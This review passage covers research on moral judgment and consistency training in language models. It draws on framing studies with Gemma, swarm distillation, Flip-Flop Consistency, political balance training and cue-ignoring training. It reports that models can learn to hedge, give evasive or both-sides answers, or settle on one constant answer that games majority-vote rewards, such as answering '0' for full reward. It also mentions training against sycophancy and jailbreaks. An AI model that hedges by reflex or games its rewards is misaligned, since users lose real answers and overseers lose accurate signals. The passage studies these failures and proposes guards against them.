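Researchers can also look inside a base model to see whether it represents two stories differently even when its answers don't show the difference. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz did this in *Decoded but Unused* (2026) with Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, before and after instruction tuning. They wrote 100 dilemmas based on events in *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each had a version sympathetic to the person who acted, a version that condemned the act, and an abstract summary.

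To measure behaviour, they subtracted the model's logit for "No" from its logit for "Yes" (the act was justified) and compared this gap across the sympathetic and condemning versions. Logits are the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next word.

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards "Yes" in the sympathetic version, in logits | +0.04 | +12.18 |
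| Dilemmas that shifted towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Accuracy of a simple classifier that reads the framing from the model's activations | 92% | 97% |
| Alignment between framing and judgment at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A shift of 12.18 logits multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about 200,000, while a shift of 0.04 multiplies them by 1.04. The tuned model was almost certain to answer "No" to the average condemning version and was nearly undecided on the average sympathetic one. The base model's answers did not change, even though a classifier could identify from its activations which version it had been given.

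One possible explanation is that tuning brought two directions in the model's activations closer together. Konrad and colleagues calculated the first as the average difference between the activations for sympathetic and condemning versions. The second, which they also calculated, separates "Yes" from "No" in the model's output. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. It was 0.31 in the tuned model, 8.4 times its value at the same layer of the base model. An alignment of 0.31 is still modest, and the ratio is large partly because the base model's value is so close to 0.

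They also neutralised ten of the tuned model's attention heads (components that carry information between words), and the shift fell from 12.18 to 5.04. Neutralising ten randomly chosen heads left it almost unchanged. The tuned model was therefore using the framing to reach its answer. The collapse explanation predicts that tuned answers stop depending on the text, so it fails for this model on these stories.

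"Framing" may not be the right word for what changed. In one *Attack on Titan* example, the sympathetic narrator explains that every nation has agreed to exterminate his people, and the condemning narrator is a refugee boy whose family and village are crushed. Each version includes facts that the other leaves out, so a careful judge might well reach a different verdict depending on which one they read. These are not variants in the strict sense, and the shift reflects a response to both wording and content. A control on ten dilemmas kept the length, style and emotional vocabulary the same and still produced a shift of 10.78, but it did not separate the facts from the point of view.

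The exceptions suggest that content played a large part in the tuned model's verdicts. In 17 dilemmas, the sympathetic version made the verdict harsher. In 15 of these, the narrator was the wrongdoer, such as an abusive parent or an executioner, explaining a plainly wrong act. A model that responded only to a sympathetic tone would have been more lenient.

The base model may have shown no shift because it was about to continue the story instead of answering the question. The measure compares "Yes" with "No" even when the model gives both words a low probability. The comparison also covers only one pair of models. Nine other tuned models from three families shifted in the same direction, by between 3.6 and 17.75 logits, but Konrad and colleagues did not test the base versions.

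Other internal evidence on tuning is mixed. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly pairs of moral prompts affect the attention heads in seven models before and after instruction tuning. The total effect shrank by 48% in Llama-3.2-1B and 46% in Qwen2.5-3B, but it grew by 13% and 20% in two larger Qwen models. Each head's share of the effect changed little. According to the study, raw sizes can mislead, so a smaller total does not by itself mean that a model uses moral content less.

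### What a test for collapse needs

To show that tuning caused response collapse, a researcher has to compare the same model before and after tuning and vary both the wording and the morally relevant facts. The researcher also has to run each prompt several times, because base models are much noisier than tuned ones. The table shows why all of these steps matter. It gives the expected share of comparisons in which the verdict differs for four hypothetical models that choose between "permit" and "forbid". Each case is paired with one that deserves the opposite verdict.

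| Model | Same prompt twice | Two wordings of a case | A case and its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model that guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Base model that gives the fitting verdict 80% of the time | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| Tuned model that gives the fitting verdict 98% of the time | 4% | 4% | 96% |
| Tuned model that says "forbid" 98% of the time, whatever the case | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Only the partner cases distinguish the two tuned models. The base models are needed to tell what tuning changed. If the collapsed model came from the base model that gave the fitting verdict 80% of the time, tuning removed a real response to the facts. If it came from the base model that guessed, tuning only replaced random answers with a constant one.

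Measuring the base model fairly is the hardest part. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) offers a usable method. It gives the base and tuned models the same plain text, without the formatting that marks chat turns, and stops just before the option letter. It then reads the probability of each letter across eight orderings of the options. If the letters together receive less than half of the model's probability, the study treats the model as not engaging with the options. That rule would show whether Gemma's base version was answering the question or just continuing the story. The probabilities also give the noise floor directly, since two answers sampled from a model that puts 80% on one of two options will differ 32% of the time.

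Requiring a model to answer with a letter still prevents it from hedging, so a complete test would also need an "it depends" option or open-ended replies. A few cases with obvious verdicts would also help, because if the base model can't answer those, we can't say that tuning took away its judgment on the hard ones.

None of the five before-and-after comparisons meets all of these conditions on moral questions.

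| Study | What differs between versions | What a test of collapse would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Tjuatja and colleagues | Loaded wording, spelling errors | Cases that deserve different verdicts, and a place for hedges |
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Option order | Cases that differ in one relevant fact |
| Fierro and colleagues | Paraphrase, negation | Moral questions and preference tuning |
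| Cheung and colleagues | Reversed questions, action or inaction | Cases that deserve different verdicts |
| Konrad and colleagues | Sympathetic or condemning story | Wording and facts changed separately |

Fierro and colleagues come closest to a full test of genuine invariance, because they check whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and change under negation. Their results count against collapse. The contrast pairs in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas and the simulations by Libert and colleagues change morally relevant facts, but only in models that developers had already tuned.

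The missing experiment would be inexpensive. A researcher could write 100 pairs of dilemmas, put each dilemma in four wordings, and run each prompt ten times on a base model and on the checkpoints saved after supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. That makes 32,000 answers, about a quarter as many as Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected for their Reddit study. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 have public checkpoints for these stages, and comparing the stages could show whether any loss of content sensitivity begins in preference tuning or earlier, in supervised tuning, where much of the narrowing on single prompts took place.

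## What happens when consistency becomes the training target

Developers can also train a model directly to give the same answer to every variant of a question. The aim is sensible, because people shouldn't get different advice for phrasing a question differently. But this training can teach the model to give a fixed answer, which a consistency score would not detect.

### Why a fixed answer satisfies an agreement loss

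Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss. An agreement loss measures how far apart the model's answers to two variants are. Suppose a model forbids smuggling the medicine with probability 0.8 under one wording and 0.6 under another. Measured by KL divergence, the loss for this pair of wordings is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.09

The loss for a pair is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and the total is the average over all questions. The weigher has a total loss of zero because it gives each dilemma the same verdict in every wording. The hedger and the rule-follower also have a loss of zero, and so does a model that splits its probability evenly between "permit" and "forbid" on every prompt. The loss can't distinguish these four models because it only compares wordings of the same question.

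Many methods use cross-entropy, which adds the entropy of the target answers to the KL divergence. A model that is unsure about a hard case and splits 60/40 under both wordings then has a loss of 0.67, while a model that always hedges still has a loss of zero. Selecting the version with the lowest loss would therefore select the model that always hedges.

### Swarm distillation

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) described this problem in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, which introduced an early method called swarm distillation. They trained T0, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on 11 sets of language-understanding questions, each with 4 to 15 prompt formats. The model answered each unlabelled question in every format, and its answer in one format became the training target for another. Hejabi and colleagues later proved that such training moves an answer's probability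 in every format towards the average across formats. For example, probabilities of 90%, 90% and 30% would all move towards 70%.

Zhou and colleagues used three safeguards. They held the target fixed during each update, so that training changed only the answer it was correcting. They froze the original model and trained a small add-on (LoRA). They chose which checkpoint to keep by tracking Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that one dominant label produces, and stopped where kappa began to fall steadily. The table shows accuracy on six of the data sets with and without the last two safeguards.

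| Data set | Original model | All weights trained | Add-on only | Add-on and kappa rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze (choose a story's ending) | 86.5% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 87.3% |
| COPA (choose a cause or effect) | 78.0% | 54.0% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 64.6% | 59.6% | 54.0% | 75.2% |
| CommitmentBank (same task, three labels) | 46.4% | 8.9% | 44.6% | 47.6% |
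| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 69.2% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 58.3% |
| WiC (same word, same meaning?) | 50.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 55.4% |

When Zhou and colleagues trained all the weights without the kappa rule, the model collapsed on almost every data set. Its 50.0% accuracy on WiC is what a model would get by giving every question the same label on a balanced test with two labels. Its 8.9% on CommitmentBank is far below chance, probably because the model gave nearly every question a rare label.

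With all the safeguards, accuracy rose on 9 of the 11 data sets, by up to 10.6 points, so agreement training can improve a model. But the kappa rule was not fully reliable. On WSC, kappa rose from 0.26 to 0.46 while accuracy fell by 10.9 points, although another checkpoint from the same run beat the original model.

Later tests of the method were less favourable. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, applied it to Llama 2 chat models and measured how often their open-ended answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation across 11 phrasings of a request fell from 15.6 to 14.8 points, but the average win rate also fell, from 29.2% to 26.4%. The model did worse on both its best and its worst phrasings. They suspect the model overfitted to its own outputs. When Hejabi and colleagues tried the method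 on Qwen2.5-3B, average agreement fell by 0.4 points, while mean F1 rose by 1.4.

### Flip-Flop Consistency

Hejabi and colleagues designed Flip-Flop Consistency (2025) to avoid averaging good answers with bad ones. The model answers each question in every format. If more than half of the formats give the same answer, that answer becomes the label, and training makes it more probable in all of them. If no answer has a majority, the question contributes nothing to the loss. The method also finds the formats that favour the majority answer most confidently and moves the predictions in the remaining formats towards the average of theirs.

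Across the same 11 data sets, this training raised Qwen2.5-3B's pairwise agreement by an average of 11.62 points and its mean F1 by an average of 8.94. Llama-3.2-3B gained 14.21 points in agreement and 7.98 in F1. The gains depended partly on the quality of the majority labels, as these results for Qwen show.

| Data set | F1 of the majority labels before training | Agreement, before and after | Mean F1, before and after |
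|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | 89.2 | 85.2% → 97.3% | 85.4 → 96.3 |
| RTE | 83.1 | 85.1% → 93.4% | 77.9 → 81.6 |
| HellaSwag (how does a scene continue?) | 37.8 | 50.9% → 77.0% | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| WSC | 38.7 | 74.3% → 75.2% | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| WiC | 1.2 | 85.0% → 87.0% | 11.5 → 10.0 |

On WiC, 99.6% of the questions had a majority label, but those labels were almost useless. Training made the model more consistent but slightly less accurate. This is the danger behind Hejabi and colleagues' warning about collapsed models.

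F1 doubled on HellaSwag despite poor labels, so poor labels need not lead to a poor model. Hejabi and colleagues also found evidence against collapse in the model's representations. On RTE, the representations of questions with the same correct label moved closer together, while the two labels' groups moved slightly further apart.

All of these checks use correct answers. The training itself doesn't need them, but Hejabi and colleagues chose which checkpoint to keep by its F1 on labelled questions. Researchers who train a model on moral dilemmas have no correct answers to score against, so they can't use F1 to detect response collapse.

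### A majority vote without an answer key

Suppose a model replies "it depends" to a dilemma 55% of the time and "no" 45% of the time, whatever the wording. If it answers five wordings once each, "it depends" will be the majority answer 59% of the time. If training then raises the model's rate of hedging to 59%, the hedge will be the majority answer 67% of the time in the next round. If each round of training continues to match the model's rate of hedging to the last majority rate, that figure will rise to 80%, 94% and then 99.8%. The model will end up hedging almost always because it began with a ten-point preference for hedging, without any evidence that the hedge was right.

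*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. Its first proposition is that rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer drives the probability of its most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. The proof covers one prompt at a time, but a model can also learn a single answer that wins the majority vote on every prompt. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model worked out how many grams of sugar a solution needed and derived the top speed of a wheel, then gave "0" as its final answer to both. It earned the full reward each time because all its attempts agreed.

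Flip-Flop Consistency skips questions without a majority answer, which could worsen response collapse on value questions. A hedge fits every wording of a question, so it easily becomes the majority answer, but a model that wavers between "permit" and "forbid" may have no majority. The remaining training questions would then be mostly those the model already hedges on.

One safeguard is to compute the majority answer once, before training, and never update it. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) does this to stop a video model from settling on consistent but wrong outputs, such as empty masks where it should have outlined an object. A fixed target would also stop the round-by-round escalation in the example above. But it wouldn't help if the model already hedged on most questions before training, because most of the targets would be hedges.

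Training on votes does not always reinforce mistakes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when a majority-vote reward can replace checking answers. In its explanation, this depends on whether the errors in the votes share a component across a batch of questions. Errors in different directions could largely cancel out, which might explain a gain like the one on HellaSwag. Unwarranted hedges all push the model in the same direction, so they are unlikely to cancel.

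### Training for political balance

The published case closest to value questions is about politics. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to treat counterpart topics from the left and right, such as Obama and Reagan, the same way. A judge model rated each reply on a five-point scale from left-leaning to right-leaning, and replies in the middle earned the highest reward.

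Phan and colleagues report that training for balance alone pushes a model towards hedging, refusal and both-sides answers. They therefore multiplied the balance reward by a helpfulness score, so evasive answers earn little even when they are perfectly balanced. If they had added the scores instead, those answers would have kept their balance reward. They also trained the model on a separate set of prompts where they rewarded only helpfulness.

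On their test, the balanced treatment score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and the helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best commercial model they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% on balanced treatment and 87.6% on helpfulness. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training and GPT-5.5 graded the test replies, so the gains do not come only from fitting one judge's preferences.

This is good evidence that a reward can make a model more balanced without making it evasive, but weaker evidence of content sensitivity. The reward peaks at the midpoint on every topic, so a model could earn it with detailed, helpful replies that always take a middle position, even when the evidence favours one side. Further tests measured whether the trained model values different groups' lives equally, whether it helps both political sides and where its policy preferences lie, but they do not show whether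 its verdict changes when a decisive fact changes.

### Training models to ignore cues

Another kind of consistency training teaches a model to behave the same with and without irrelevant cues, such as a user saying "I believe the answer is B". *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way, using the model's own replies as targets. The model became less susceptible to the cues.

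Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, point out that earlier evaluations of this method and three others used only cues that named a wrong answer. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with all four methods and tested correct cues as well. Training reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones. On questions that the models got wrong without a cue, the two reductions differed by between −2 and +7 percentage points. All four training losses are lowest when the model ignores the cue, and 80% of the training cues were wrong.

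One trained Gemma model answered "D" on 54% of questions that had no cue. Such a model seems to resist a cue for B, much as a model that hedges seems to resist rewording. Gupta and colleagues applied a stricter count, which treated every wrong answer as following the cue and left out questions whose correct answer was the letter the model chose most often. By this count, the training had removed only 18% of cue following when the cue came just after the options, and 10% when it came at the end of the prompt.

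These were factual questions, so they are only loosely comparable to moral ones. A bare hint doesn't show whether it is right, but a dilemma can include the fact that the medicine is now legal. It should therefore be easier to train a model to respond to the right moral facts, provided its training includes examples in which those facts matter.

Some methods change the prompt but not the model's weights. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) had models consider the opposite framing of a question about a stereotype, write fairness guidelines and revise their answer. This reduced the gap in bias between framings by 92% on average on the BBQ benchmark. They measured the gap on BBQ's ambiguous questions, whose correct answer is always "Unknown", so a model that always answered "Unknown" would have no gap. BBQ also contains versions with enough evidence to identify the right person, and those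 would show whether the revised answers still follow the evidence.

### Guards against a fixed answer

The simplest guard is to include contrast pairs in the training data and give the model a penalty when its answers to the two cases are too similar. For pairs that deserve opposite verdicts, the loss could be

(divergence between wordings) + λ × (1 − distance between a case and its partner)

Here the distance is the total variation distance between the two sets of answer probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The hedger now has a loss of λ, while the weigher still has zero. As with the content flip rate, the direction of the change has to count, or a model that got every pair backwards would also have a loss of zero.

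A researcher without contrast pairs could instead reward variety across questions. The table shows what four responders would score on ten dilemmas, half of which deserve "permit". Each measure is calculated from answer probabilities.

| Responder | Divergence between wordings | Entropy of all answers pooled (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Distance between a case and its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
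| Weigher | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule-follower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even split on every prompt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the entropy of the pooled answers rules out the hedger and the rule-follower, but a model that splits its answers evenly on every prompt gets the full reward. Rewarding the mutual information between prompts and answers fixes this, though it still rewards a model for changing its answers in response to irrelevant features. If nearly all the dilemmas deserved "forbid", it would also push the model to permit some actions it should forbid, so the dilemmas need a roughly even mix of correct verdicts.

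Contrast in the training data doesn't guarantee success. Gupta and colleagues used the correct labels to build training targets, so that the model would learn to keep following correct cues. Cues that named correct answers did keep more of their influence, but so did cues that named wrong ones. However, in a 2026 study they cite, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and made the cues right half the time, and their models kept their performance when the cue was right. The studies differ in method and models, but an even balance of cases seems a sensible starting point for moral contrast pairs too.

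Researchers also need held-out cases that differ in kind from the training cases, including some whose verdict should change. A model trained on many pairs about legalised medicines might learn to permit anything described as newly legal, so the held-out cases could depend on a promise that someone has released or an order that a commander has withdrawn. The decisive fact should also appear at different points in the prompt. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, two of the four methods removed at least 80% of harmful cue following when the cue came first, as it had in training, but only 14% to 28% when it came after the options.

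The held-out cases can also replace the missing F1 for deciding when to stop training. A researcher would track the wording and content flip rates at every checkpoint and keep the last checkpoint before the content flip rate starts to fall.
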